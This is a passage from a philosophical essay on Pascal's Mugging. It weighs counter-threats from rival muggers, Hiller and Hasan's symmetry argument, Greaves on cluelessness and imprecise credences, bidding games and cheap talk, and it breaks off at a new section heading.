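Whether the mugger has the powers is one matter, and which way he would use them is another. Let s be the probability that he has them, given that he has made his demand. Let d be how much likelier he is, if he has them, to kill the people after a refusal than after a payment. Without the powers he can't kill them at all, and the agent's choice doesn't affect whether he has them, so:

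p = s × d

Hiller and Hasan's footnote concerns s. To see how much difference it could make, suppose an agent gives a stranger a 10⁻²⁰ chance of having the powers before he speaks. (Earlier, 10⁻²⁰ was the value of p as a whole, but here it covers the powers alone.) Suppose also that a stranger without powers has a one in a million chance of making this sort of demand, and a stranger with them has a one in a billion chance. The demand then makes the powers a thousand times less likely, and s falls to 10⁻²³.

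Now let d be 0.2. A mugger who has the powers would then kill the people with a probability of, for example, 60 per cent after a refusal and 40 per cent after a payment. His words are only weakly linked to his actions, and he is far less reliable than the mugger with a record. Still, p is 2 × 10⁻²⁴ and pN is 2 × 10¹⁶ expected lives, so the agent pays.

The mugger's demand can make his claim far less credible and still give the agent a reason to pay, if it lowers the probability of the reverse claim even more. Assume for simplicity that a stranger with the powers will kill the people after one of the two choices and not after the other. Before he speaks, the agent has no idea which choice that is, so a and b are each 5 × 10⁻²¹. This is McCabe's tie, and p is zero. Suppose that after he speaks the total drops to 10⁻²³ and the agent divides it 60 to 40, which makes a 6 × 10⁻²⁴ and b 4 × 10⁻²⁴.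 The mugger's claim is now over 800 times less credible than before, as Hiller and Hasan would expect, but its reverse is 1,250 times less credible. The agent now has a reason to pay because the claim has become more likely than its reverse.

A demand would count against paying only if it lowered a by a larger factor than b, and the small size of the sum gives no reason to expect that. It is strange for a being with such powers to want five dollars, but it is at least as strange for him to ask for five dollars while planning a massacre if he gets them. The mugger's claim is much less credible than its denial, but nearly all the probability of the denial comes from the case in which he has no powers and so kills nobody whatever the agent does.

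Nobody knows enough about the motives of powerful beings to be sure that the demand lowers s so far that d no longer matters. With d at 0.2, the agent would keep its money only if s were below 5 × 10⁻⁴³. If s started at 10⁻²⁰, the demand would have to be more than 2 × 10²² times likelier from a stranger without powers than from one with them. If one powerless stranger in a million would make it, fewer than one powerful being in 2 × 10²⁸ could do so. Elithrion, another commenter under Pentashagon's post, agreed that a mugger of this kind wouldn't be after the money and suggested that he might just be curious how his victim would answer. If even one powerful being in a trillion made the demand out of boredom or curiosity, s would stay far above the threshold.

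The mugger's possible curiosity is a more promising way to challenge d. A being who only wants to hear the answer may not intend to kill anyone afterwards, or may treat the two answers alike. Someone in the 2007 thread proposed that a real Pascal's Mugging would most likely be a test of whether our simulation calculates expected utility coherently, with termination for failing, but didn't say which answer would fail. If a being secretly reversed the consequences, like the would-be god who planned to torture people only if the victim paid, d would be negative.

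An agent could reasonably give such stories a good deal of weight, but it could hardly give them exactly the weight that brings d to zero. With s at 10⁻²³, d has to be below 10⁻²⁰ before the five dollars are worth keeping. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that any mugger with real powers is an experimenter who will treat both answers alike, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to an extortionist who means what he says. Then d is 0.01, and paying is still better by 10¹⁵ expected lives. If the agent shifts a little more than 1 per cent from the experimenter to the secret reverser, d becomes negative, and the agent will do almost anything to avoid paying the mugger.

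Besides the footnote, Hiller and Hasan's main argument is about other rewards that Pascal might get by declining. It does not require the mugger's own threat to be as likely as its reverse.

Doubts about the speaker's motives create a further difficulty for a counter-mugging, since they need not apply equally to both speakers. The poster who threatened anyone who paid a mugger wanted no money, so the argument from the trifling sum lowers p but not q. If the rival's powers keep their original probability of 10⁻²⁰ and he too is 20 percentage points more likely to act as he says, q is 2 × 10⁻²¹. The rival's threat then outweighs the mugger's by a factor of a thousand, and the agent refuses to pay for fear of the rival. One could reply that a being who can torture 3↑↑↑↑3 minds would be unlikely to post on a blog, which lowers q as well. But the two discounts come from separate guesses about different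 motives, and nothing would make them match to 23 digits.

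## Can muggers who merely might exist cancel the one who speaks?

Two speakers are hard to balance because the agent can judge particular things about each of them, such as a motive or a record, which it can't do for a mugger nobody has met. The agent might therefore set every being who could conceivably reward a refusal against the one man asking for money, and find no reason to think either side outweighs the other. This idea comes from the debate over Pascal's Wager and is much older than Pascal's Mugging.

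### The many-gods objection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the Wager as a table with two choices, wagering for God or against, and two possibilities, that God exists or doesn't. Wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and the other three entries are finite. Wagering for God therefore has infinite expected utility as long as the probability that God exists is above zero.

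Critics replied that the table needs more columns. Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason in the same way. J. L. Mackie (1982) added the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile (1966) showed how easy it is to multiply gods by imagining, for every real number x, a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* cites a 1983 work by Martin for a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. A machine that dispensed infinite pleasure would serve as a rival just as well as a god.

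Hiller and Hasan cite Cargile and Ian Hacking (1972) as forerunners of their argument. Hacking insisted that the Wager is logically valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. A critic therefore has to reject a premise, and the many-gods objection rejects the Wager's decision table.

The objection is powerful because it works even if the rival gods are far less likely than the Catholic God. Suppose someone gives the Catholic God a probability of one in ten and the god who loves contemplating the number seven a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Worshipping either one has infinite expected utility, and the first infinity isn't larger than the second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who ignores the Wager and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up a believer, so going out for the hamburger has infinite expected utility too.

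The calculation no longer ranks the acts, though strictly speaking nothing has cancelled. If some god also threatens an infinite punishment, the calculation involves infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. But a critic of the Wager only has to show that the calculation fails to favour Pascal's God.

Some defenders of the Wager reply that one should then bet on the most likely god. George Schlesinger (1994) proposed that when the expected utilities are all infinite, probability should decide between the options. Defenders also gave reasons to think Pascal's God is the most likely. Jordan dismissed outlandish gods because no tradition supports them, and Lycan and Schlesinger argued that an absolutely perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than a god with special tastes. A critic who accepts Schlesinger's rule can't just invent gods and has to argue about how likely they are.

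The mugger doesn't need Schlesinger's rule, because multiplying finite stakes by their probabilities already favors the more probable payoff, and with stakes this large even a minute advantage in probability outweighs five dollars. Yudkowsky's "Professor God" defeats the Wager at almost any probability, but his counterpart in the mugging has to match the mugger's probability almost exactly. The mugger is also present in the alley, which is better support for his claim than tradition would be.

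Yudkowsky didn't find merely possible muggers reassuring. In *Pascal's Mugging*, he asks whether he should worry more about an "Unseen Magical Prankster" who might take his post literally than about the fate of the human species.

### Four bad options

Hiller and Hasan present their argument as a continuation of Bostrom's dialogue. In it, Pascal tries four ways of dealing with the mugger before anyone helps him, and each leaves him worse off than he expected.

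The victim could, like Bostrom's Pascal, set a minimum probability that the mugger will keep his promise, however large the promise. The mugger then names a reward large enough to outweigh that low probability. Pascal compares this to a contest to name the higher number, which the second player always wins.

He could instead let the probability fall as the reward grows. Pascal suggests that the chance of receiving x days of bliss is

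1 ÷ [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)]

This gives Pascal about one chance in a billion of getting a single day. However many days the mugger offers, that number multiplied by its probability is less than a millionth of a day, so no single offer is worth the wallet. The mugger then calls over his Boss, who says that whenever he would promise x days, 2ˣ others like him are silently promising the same. Pascal's total over all the possible promises now grows without limit. He thinks the story of the silent promisers is crazy and divides the total by 1,000 quadrillion, but it is still infinite.

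Pascal next proposes making the probabilities fall much faster by replacing x with 2ˣ in his formula. The mugger concedes that the mathematics works but asks why Pascal prefers this formula to the one he was content with a few minutes earlier. Pascal admits that his only reason is that he wants the offers to be bad. The Boss may also have still greater powers, and then Pascal would have to change the formula again.

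Finally, Pascal could refuse to give any probabilities. But the mugger's promise is a possibility like any other, and Pascal can't explain why he should refuse in this case and not in others.

The dialogue's criticism of the steeper formula is a little unfair. If Pascal had used the formula before he met any mugger, he wouldn't be changing his mind to protect his wallet. He would still need a reason to use it, though, and de Blanc's theorem makes one hard to find for an agent that gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability.

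### What might happen if Pascal declines

As Pascal reaches for his wallet, a stranger appears and asks everyone to imagine that Pascal refuses the mugger and that one of the mugger's companions then gives him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. The mugger calls this "outlandish", which irritates Pascal, because the mugger has insisted all evening that nothing possible should have a probability of zero.

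Just as the mugger had asked Pascal for a probability, the stranger then asks the mugger to assign one to each of the wonderful things that might follow a refusal. The mugger complains that there are too many to think of. When the stranger asks for a lower limit instead, the mugger replies that he has given his word and calls the other possibilities idle speculation.

Pascal answers with the idea of decision-theoretic salience. A possibility is salient in this sense when the agent has included it in its calculation. The agent doesn't have to think of it individually, since it may be one of a long series to which the agent has given probabilities. The mugger made his own reward salient but not the rewards for refusing, and an expected utility calculation should include both.

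The literature on Pascal's Wager contains a similar dispute. James Franklin (2018) defended Pascal, arguing that the worldly Parisians Pascal was addressing in 1660 gave a real probability only to Catholicism and atheism. Paul Saka (2018) replied that they knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the religions of the New World, and so knew how easily people could think of more. If Saka is right, the other gods belonged in the calculation whether or not anyone in Paris had included them.

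The stranger's argument works only if the missing rewards are the right size. Pascal first suggests that every scenario that breaks the laws of nature has the same minimum probability. The mugger objects that some of these scenarios are combinations of others and should be less likely. Pascal replies that the scenarios aren't independent, because if the laws can be broken once, they may be broken again. The stranger still agrees with the mugger that the scenarios can't all have the same probability.

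The stranger instead proposes pairing each remote outcome that might follow from paying with one that has the same probability and reward and might follow from refusing. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he takes it home, or in Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it. Pascal's choice affects the probability of each event, but the first is as likely if he pays as the second is if he refuses.

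Let X be the total expected value of all the remote outcomes of paying, and Y the total for refusing. Assuming that both totals are finite,

EU(pay) − EU(refuse) = X − Y − c

If X and Y are equal, only the cost of paying remains, so Pascal keeps his wallet. He hasn't capped his utilities or ignored small probabilities, and he still prefers the act with the greater expected utility. Hiller and Hasan therefore claim that their answer leaves classical decision theory unchanged.

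The stranger admits that if the two totals were not equal, maybe Pascal should accept the offer. He also grants that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but says that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to assign either side a greater total.

### Small risks that have no partner

The mugger suspects that Pascal has decided to ignore small probabilities. Hiller and Hasan agree that it would be irrational to ignore them in general, and use two everyday examples to show how their view differs.

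Driving is one example. The greenhouse gases from a single car journey have a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better. The two chances don't cancel, so Pascal counts the difference as a reason against frivolous drives. He still drives to work because he thinks the benefits outweigh the expected harm.

The other begins when the mugger points out that any large risk can be divided into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these possibilities may be less likely than the days of bliss. If Pascal ignored them one by one, he would have no reason to move, but he puts his wallet away and takes several quick steps back. The stranger explains that this is consistent because moving away makes a blow less likely at each of those instants and doesn't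 make any matching set of blows more likely.

The same test gives a sensible answer in a case from Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*. A warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Snow there is very unlikely, but nothing suggests that she would be equally likely to release the medicine after a refusal, so the agent should pay. Kaczmarek also wants people to take this gamble and refuse the mugger, but for a different reason. He would let them ignore outcomes that could happen only if their best understanding of the world were badly wrong. Hiller and Hasan don't have to draw a line between unlikely and outlandish outcomes, but they do have to find a match for each outlandish reward.

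A symmetrical partner is harder to find when the long shot is serious. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a mugger who exploits research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential rather than claiming magic powers. Hiller and Hasan reply in a footnote that their argument answers him only if the tiny risks to future people have symmetrical partners. They believe at least some of these risks do, but leave their reasons for another occasion. It would be surprising if all of them did. For example, a telescope that looks for dangerous asteroids slightly raises the chance that someone will see one in time, and there is no equally plausible way for the telescope to cause an impact.

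### Attention and evidence

The pairing works best when the mugger has only put a thought into someone's head. At one point in the dialogue he turns to the reader, suggests imagining that he is secretly the next person the reader will talk to, and recommends giving that person a wallet in the hope of an unspoken reward. Nobody has promised this reader anything. A stranger who might secretly reward the reader for giving up the wallet might just as well secretly reward them for keeping it, and nothing favours the first possibility over the second. Once the reader notices the second possibility, the first is no longer a reason to hand over the wallet. The mugger exploited salience by drawing the reader's attention to only one of the two.

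A mugger who speaks also says which act he will reward. If his words make that reward even slightly more likely than its reverse, his own pair no longer balances, and other pairs that each balance internally can't make up the difference. The totals would stay equal only if some reward for refusing became more likely by the same amount, and nothing the stranger says would have this effect.

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal says he has a low opinion of the mugger's honesty. In a Bayesian footnote, they add that the mugger's demand makes his powers less credible, but the victim's choice depends on which way the mugger would use those powers if he had them. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* said there is "no blatantly obvious reason" for a mugger to torture people only if he gets his money. An unseen being that favors people who refuse might exist, but nobody has heard one state that preference.

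A better reason to expect something large on the refusing side is that an agent that refuses still has five dollars. If rewards of 10⁴⁰ lives are possible, the money may have a better chance of securing one elsewhere than with the mugger. The agent could, for example, give it to physicists looking for signs that the world is a simulation, or save it for someone with a more convincing offer. If the chance is better elsewhere, Y is larger than X and the agent should turn the mugger away. But the two sides have not cancelled, because the agent's decision still depends on vast, improbable rewards. It would be keeping the five dollars to spend on a long shot with better odds.

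### From "no reason to prefer" to "exactly equal"

The stranger treats the totals as equal because Pascal has no reason to think one is greater. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves defends a very similar step for ordinary acts. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive. The consequences spread for thousands of years and may include a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But for every story in which helping her leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. Greaves concludes that one should give the two stories exactly equal probabilities, so the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the difference in expected value.

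Greaves doesn't think that the actual effects will cancel, and she explains why with the mathematics of random walks. If someone takes n steps, each forwards or backwards at random, the expected distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the square root of n. Small imbalances between possible muggers can add up in the same way. Suppose that an agent considers a million pairs of possible muggers, and that each pair is out of balance by one expected life, in a random direction. The average size of the total imbalance is about 800 lives. With a hundred million pairs it is about 8,000. Five dollars are worth only a thousandth of a life, so either imbalance far outweighs the money, and adding more muggers makes the problem worse. Cancellation requires every pair to match exactly, or an independent reason to think that the totals do.

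An exact match needs something like the principle of indifference, which requires an agent to give alternatives equal probabilities when it has no evidence about which is true. The principle seems right for a coin about which the agent knows nothing. It is less helpful for predicting the cover colour of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. If the agent divides the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the probability of red is one half, but if it divides them into ten colours, the probability is one tenth.

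An agent can also divide up the possible muggers in different ways. It might distinguish beings who reward payment from beings who reward refusal, and give each kind a probability of one half. It might equally well split the second kind into those who admire thrift and those who despise muggers. Each of the three kinds then gets one third, and refusal looks twice as likely to be rewarded as payment. Philosophers widely reject the principle of indifference because of paradoxes like this. Eva acknowledges this in *Principles of Indifference* before trying to rebuild the principle from comparative judgements of confidence.

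Greaves thinks that rejecting the principle altogether goes too far, since statisticians rely on something similar whenever they begin a medical trial without favouring any result. Nobody has worked out which restricted version is true, but she thinks some cases are clear. Helping the old lady is one of them, because each story about helping her has a precise counterpart.

The flying wallet almost has a match. When the stranger brings up the two sinks, the mugger jokes that his own is probably bigger. This is the right kind of objection, because a wallet flying about at random is more likely to land in a bigger sink. The stranger answers that "all in all" the totals will be equal. If they are, it isn't because this particular pair matches.

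Greaves uses the term complex cluelessness for other cases, where the reasons on each side don't mirror each other. An agent has some reason to think the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving a child's life affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. She says no plausible principle requires equal probabilities whenever the arguments on two sides are inconclusive.

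A spoken mugging is closer to this description than to the case of the old lady. People tend to do what they say, which favours paying, but a being with such powers might be testing its victims for gullibility, and some other being might admire firmness. These reasons aren't symmetrical, because the first rests on an observation about how people keep promises and the others are guesses about what such beings want. The victim may well be in the simpler situation before the mugger speaks, but afterwards has particular reasons on each side and no agreed way to weigh them.

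*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If that is right, even the exact tie in the old lady's case is in doubt, and the stranger's argument would lose its best model.

Hiller and Hasan might fall back on the view that each rational agent settles on its own probabilities. Greaves considers this as a sceptic's reply to the whole problem. Pascal could then settle on exact equality and keep his wallet without breaking any rule. But if his neighbour settled on slightly different numbers, she would have to pay, and Pascal couldn't tell her that she had overlooked anything.

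### Averaging over the uncertainty

An agent that can't tell whether the mugger's harm or some unseen rival's has the higher net probability could try averaging over its own uncertainty. Suppose its best guess for both is 10⁻²⁰. It is fairly confident in that figure for the mugger but less sure about the rival, for whom it thinks 10⁻²¹, 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁹ are equally likely to be right. The average of those three is 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰, so the rival now counts for nearly four times as much as the mugger, only because the agent is less sure about him.

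The arithmetic comes from Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, though he uses it for another purpose. In his sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that such small probabilities are very hard to estimate and that a small mistake may matter a great deal, and asks him to plan for his own errors. Pascal imagines two kinds of mugger whom he is equally likely to meet. The more credible kind has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest and the less credible kind 10⁻²⁰, but Pascal cannot tell them apart. Whichever kind he thinks he has met, the average probability that the mugger is honest is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

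Suppose a mugger offers Pascal something that, by Pascal's own estimate of the odds, is worth one and a half times his wallet. If Pascal thinks the mugger is the more credible kind, the offer is really worth about three quarters of the wallet, and he should plan to refuse. If he thinks the mugger is the less credible kind, the mugger has to promise far more to make up for the lower estimate, and the offer is really worth more than 7,500 times the wallet. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and accept offers from those who seem especially untrustworthy, which he finds bizarre. Russell's model contains no rival, so it doesn't directly test the stranger's argument, but it does show that an agent that accounts for its own ignorance won't generally arrive at a tie.

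### When the agent has no single probability

Perhaps an agent with so little to go on shouldn't have a precise probability at all. One objection to Pascal's Wager is that giving God's existence a probability of even one half would be pretending to have evidence. We know at least as little about unseen muggers, so someone who says the two sides are exactly equal is making a very precise claim without evidence.

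The alternative is to have imprecise credences, which means having a set of probability functions instead of one. The set contains every function that the agent's evidence doesn't rule out. Greaves uses these sets to explore what cluelessness might be, and she compares three rules for acting on them. The liberal rule permits an act unless some other act has higher expected utility on *every* function in the set. The restrictive rule permits it only if no other act has higher expected utility on *any* of them. On the supervaluational rule, if the functions disagree about whether an act is best, it is indeterminate whether the agent may choose it.

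In the running example, let q now cover all the merely possible muggers who would do harm if the agent paid, and let the stakes be 10⁴⁰ lives on each side. The agent's choice then depends on p − q, and the table shows what each rule implies.

| What the agent's evidence allows p − q to be | Liberal rule | Restrictive rule | Supervaluational rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | Must refuse | Must refuse | Must refuse |
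| Anything from −10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ | May do either | May do neither | No determinate answer |
| Anything from 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻²⁰ | Must pay | Must pay | Must pay |

The five dollars settle the matter in the first row but are irrelevant in the second, where the functions disagree by up to 2 × 10²⁰ lives and the money, worth a thousandth of a life, is too little to make them agree. Neither agent has a reason to think paying is better than refusing, but only the agent in the first row is required to keep its money.

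Changing the price shows which of these situations an agent is in. Suppose the mugger offered to pay the agent five dollars for saying yes, with all other terms unchanged. An agent with an exact tie would change its answer, while an agent whose probabilities give expected values ranging widely on both sides of zero would be as unsure as before.

Greaves draws a related contrast with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good options. Most people in the donkey's position would pick one without unease, because they would know the options were equally good. A donor wondering whether a donation will do more harm than good doesn't know this, and would feel much less comfortable picking at random. The stranger needs Pascal to be in the donkey's position, so that the value of the wallet can decide his choice. But if there are too many possibilities to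 think of, Pascal seems more like the donor.

Hiller and Hasan could make the weaker claim that Pascal may keep his wallet if the liberal rule is right and the second row describes him. That would still rebut the mugger's claim that refusing is a mistake. But it has two problems. First, the agent's evidence has to allow for a negative p − q, and a mugger with a good enough record could rule that out. Second, the liberal rule also permits Pascal to pay, and at these stakes it would permit him to hand over his house and life savings as well, which most people would call foolish.

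Imprecision would also be dangerous if it spread to everyday choices. Stepping away from the mugger, like paying him, might please or offend some unseen being. If the probabilities of that were imprecise too, a range of 10²⁰ lives in either direction would far exceed any ordinary benefit of avoiding a blow to the head, and the liberal rule would permit Pascal to stand still. Hiller and Hasan therefore need exact ties in everyday life even more than they need one in the alley. They have a good claim to the everyday ties, because nobody has told Pascal that anything vast depends on where he stands, and each story about a being who is offended if he moves has an exact counterpart in which the same being is offended if he stays put.

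## What happens when muggers and rivals can raise their bids?

A mugger and a rival standing in the same alley can each hear the other's threat and then name a bigger number, since naming one takes no effort. An unseen being who might reward a refusal can't raise his bid in this way because he never makes an offer.

The order in which the mugger and a rival speak therefore matters. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger wins by speaking last, after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. A rival who speaks after the mugger has the same advantage over him.

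### The bidding game

Suppose the mugger only wants the agent to pay and the rival only wants it to refuse. Let p(N) be the net probability of the mugger's harm once he has named N lives, and q(M) the net probability of the rival's harm once he has named M. Both may fall as the numbers rise, because the agent may doubt bigger threats more. The rule for two threats becomes:

pay if p(N) × N − q(M) × M > c

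If neither product has an upper limit, the rival can answer any N with an M that makes the agent refuse, and the mugger can answer any M with an N that makes the agent pay. Whoever has just lost therefore has a reason to change his number. This means no pair of numbers is an equilibrium, which game theorists define as a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only his own.

In the table, the agent is equally suspicious of both speakers and halves its confidence each time the number of lives grows tenfold. Each speaker's new bid replaces his old one.

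| Latest bid | Net probability | Expected lives | What the agent does | Expected loss if it does so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugger: 10⁴⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | Pays | 0.001 |
| Rival: 10⁴¹ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ | Refuses | 10²⁰ |
| Mugger: 10⁴² | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | Pays | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Rival: 10⁴³ | 1.25 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.25 × 10²² | Refuses | 2.5 × 10²¹ |

The agent becomes more sceptical with every bid, but not by enough to offset the higher stakes. Each bid also leaves it worse off, even when the bid leads it to keep its five dollars.

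A deadline would stop the bidding. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that real muggings have a time limit and that there are only finitely many threats of a hundred words or fewer. But the agent's choice would then depend on who spoke last or who knew the most compact notation for big numbers.

A mugger gains nothing by raising the bid if the agent's credence falls at least as fast as the stakes rise. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, describes such a prior, which gives roughly a 1 in 10ⁿ chance that someone has the power to affect 10ⁿ people. Threats to 10⁴⁰ people and to 10⁵⁰ people are then both worth one expected life, before the agent considers whether the mugger would use his power as he says. If the agent thinks paying would change the chance of that by one in a hundred, the threat is worth 0.01 of a life, or 50 dollars, and the agent pays. If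 it thinks the change would be one in ten thousand, the threat is worth 50 cents and the agent refuses.

This prior also makes it much easier for a rival to offset the mugger's threat. If the threat is worth 0.01 of a life, the rival only has to be about 90 per cent as believable as the mugger, because the remaining tenth of the threat is worth no more than the five dollars. Their believability no longer has to match to 23 digits. But the prior has already made the stakes small, so the rival contributes little to the result.

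The mugger may still be able to switch to threatening beings other than people. Someone in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* suggested that he could threaten to create an enormous factory farm of pigs in another world. If the agent cares about pigs but its prior penalises only claims about large numbers of people, the mugger can keep raising his bid by increasing the number of pigs.

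Another reader of the same post found a way for the mugger to win without naming a number. The mugger threatens a harm equal to twice the cost of paying, divided by the probability that his statement is true. If the agent's probability is 10⁻²⁰, the threat is to 2 × 10¹⁷ lives. If the agent lowers its probability to 10⁻³⁰, the threat grows to 2 × 10²⁷ lives. Either way the expected harm is worth ten dollars, so the agent pays five to avoid it. The trick fails only if the agent's credence falls so steeply as the threat grows that no number of lives makes the expected harm large enough. For example, if the agent values every threat at 50 cents, no number of lives will bring the expected harm to ten dollars.

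### A pledge to match any number

A rival could try to end the bidding by promising in advance to match whatever the mugger says, as the counter-threat in *A possible solution to pascals mugging* (2012) did for any higher number its poster found plausible. Matching makes M equal to N, so the agent pays if

(p − q) × N > c

The mugger can no longer win by naming a number the rival hasn't matched. But if he is even slightly more believable than the rival, a bigger number still helps him, because it multiplies the difference between p and q. If the agent finds the rival 99.9 per cent as believable as the mugger, and its probabilities stay the same, raising both threats from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ lives increases the balance in favour of paying from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁷ expected lives.

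The pledger may be less believable than the mugger, because a mugger with limited powers can choose a number within them, while a pledger who promises to match *any* number would need unlimited powers to be sure of keeping his promise. He could compensate by promising a large multiple of the mugger's number, but he would have to choose the multiple before he knew how convincing the mugger would be.

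The mugger can also attack the pledge directly, by promising to undo the rival's massacre if the agent pays. Let r be the probability that he succeeds if the rival carries out his threat after a payment. The rival's net probability falls from q to q × (1 − r). If the two threats had cancelled exactly, the agent now pays if

r × q × M > c

In the running example, qM is 10²⁰ lives and c is 0.001 of a life, so r only has to exceed 10⁻²³. It could easily be far larger, because if the rival can kill people outside our world, the mugger might have such powers too. Suppose that in that case the mugger has a one in a hundred chance of being what he claims, and an even chance of rescuing the victims if he is. Then r is 0.005, and his promise adds 5 × 10¹⁷ expected lives in favour of paying.

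The rival can reply that he will rescue the mugger's victims if the agent refuses. This lowers p in the same way, and if the agent gives the two rescues exactly the same probability, the tie returns. The mugger can then promise to block the rescue.

A third speaker might join in and pledge to massacre 10⁴⁰ people if the agent refuses a mugger for fear of a rival. If the agent believes all three speakers equally, two threats now favour paying and one favours refusing, so it pays. A fourth speaker can restore the tie by threatening the same massacre if the agent pays. As long as newcomers keep joining the weaker side, the agent pays when the number of speakers is odd and keeps its money when it is even.

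A pledge to outdo every other pledge wouldn't settle the matter, because both sides can make it. Suppose the mugger promises that the expected harm from his threat will be twice that from the rival's, and the rival promises the reverse. Both promises can be true only if both expected harms are zero. If either is above zero, at least one promise is false, and the agent has to decide which one to believe.

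### Who would carry out the threat?

In game theory, a threat is credible if the person who makes it would have a reason to carry it out when the time came. The mugger has a reason to *make* his threat, since he gets five dollars if it works, but none to carry it out once the agent has refused. The pledger is in a similar position once the agent has paid, because the mugger already has the five dollars and punishing the agent won't bring them back.

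People often carry out such threats anyway to protect their reputations. A mugger who lets one victim refuse without consequences will find the next one harder to frighten, and a pledger who never punishes anyone will stop deterring people. But this works only if other people find out. In Yudkowsky's version, the people who would be killed are in a simulation that nobody in our world can see. A commenter on his *Pascal's Mugging* asked whether a being would spend resources on a harm that the person it was threatening couldn't verify, and the same doubt applies to the pledger.

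Another problem is that a pledger who cares enough about other people to protect strangers from muggers is unlikely to torture or kill 10⁴⁰ people over a five-dollar payment. A malicious pledger's threat is more believable, but he has less reason to offer anyone protection.

One LessWrong commenter thought this kind of reasoning completely answered the mugger's argument. The commenter compared the mugger to an emailer who claims to be a Nigerian prince and promises a very large reward for five dollars. Once the emailer has the five dollars, he does best to keep them and send nothing. The recipient can work this out in advance, however large the promised reward.

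Someone replied that this was only an approximation, because there is a very slim chance that the sender believes in keeping his promises even when it is against his interests. A chance that slim doesn't matter in most transactions, but it matters in the running example if it raises p above 10⁻⁴³. An agent that works backwards from the other player's interests gets a probability of zero only if it is *certain* the other player will follow them.

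### When talk is cheap

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it, it binds nobody and it can't be checked. If everyone who might be speaking would send the same message, the listener learns nothing from it about who is speaking.

The mugger's demand looks like an extreme case. A stranger who asks for five dollars might have no powers, might have them and intend to kill if the agent refuses, or might have them and intend to kill if the agent *pays*. If all three kinds of stranger want the money, each will say whatever is most likely to get it, so they will all make the same threat. Hearing the threat therefore doesn't change the probability of any of the three possibilities.

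This is a better argument for cancellation than insisting that the mugger's words prove nothing, because it explains why they wouldn't. If the agent began with a perfect tie between the threat and its reverse, the threat wouldn't break the tie. Higher bids from the mugger or the rival wouldn't break it either, because a bigger number would be as uninformative as a smaller one.

One of Yudkowsky's readers came close to this argument, doubting that anyone could assume honesty from a speaker with a "blatantly obvious incentive to lie". The reader suggested that a being able to destroy vast populations with less effort than it takes to earn five dollars would do better to exaggerate its powers tenfold or a hundredfold and demand six dollars, or ten. In the reader's view, the number no longer mattered once it was too big to check or imagine, and the agent faced either overwhelming force, to which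 it had to submit, or a bluff, which it should ignore.

The reply was that the agent can't tell which of the two it is facing. Even if the chance that the mugger is telling the truth is only one divided by the square root of the number he names, the expected harm is still the square root of that number. For a threat to 10⁴⁰ lives, the probability is 10⁻²⁰, as in the running example, and the expected loss is 10²⁰ lives.

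The cheap-talk argument avoids this reply only if all kinds of mugger are *exactly* equally likely to make the threat. Suppose the agent starts with a tie and, after hearing the demand, gives the stranger a 10⁻²⁰ chance of having the powers. It thinks that nearly all muggers with such powers say whatever will get them the money, but that one in a trillion is incapable of lying. These rare honest muggers give the massacre a net probability of 10⁻³², which makes the threat worth 10⁸ expected lives, so the agent pays.

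Claims that any mugger could make also don't create a tie where there wasn't one before. Before anyone has spoken to it, an agent may well think that beings who kill when refused are more common than beings who kill when paid, since extortion is a familiar motive. If every kind of mugger then makes the same threat, that imbalance remains.

A comment in *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* points out that if a mugger's words change a probability by only one in a googolplex, they can decide what the agent does only if its probabilities were already balanced to within one in a googolplex, because any larger imbalance would outweigh them. The mugger's words therefore matter most to an agent that was almost perfectly balanced before he spoke, which is how people who believe in cancellation say the agent should be. The same discussion questions whether a Solomonoff prior would allow so small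 a change, since describing the mugger's hypothesis surely takes less than a googol bytes.

A mugger who wants to be believed can do something that an impostor couldn't. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter demanded a hundred-dollar donation to a charity and threatened to blow up the Sun. The other person refused, but agreed that it would be different if the commenter first blew up the Moon as a warning. To counterbalance such a mugger, a rival would have to give an equally impressive demonstration, because naming a bigger number wouldn't be enough.

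### A world in which everyone is a mugger

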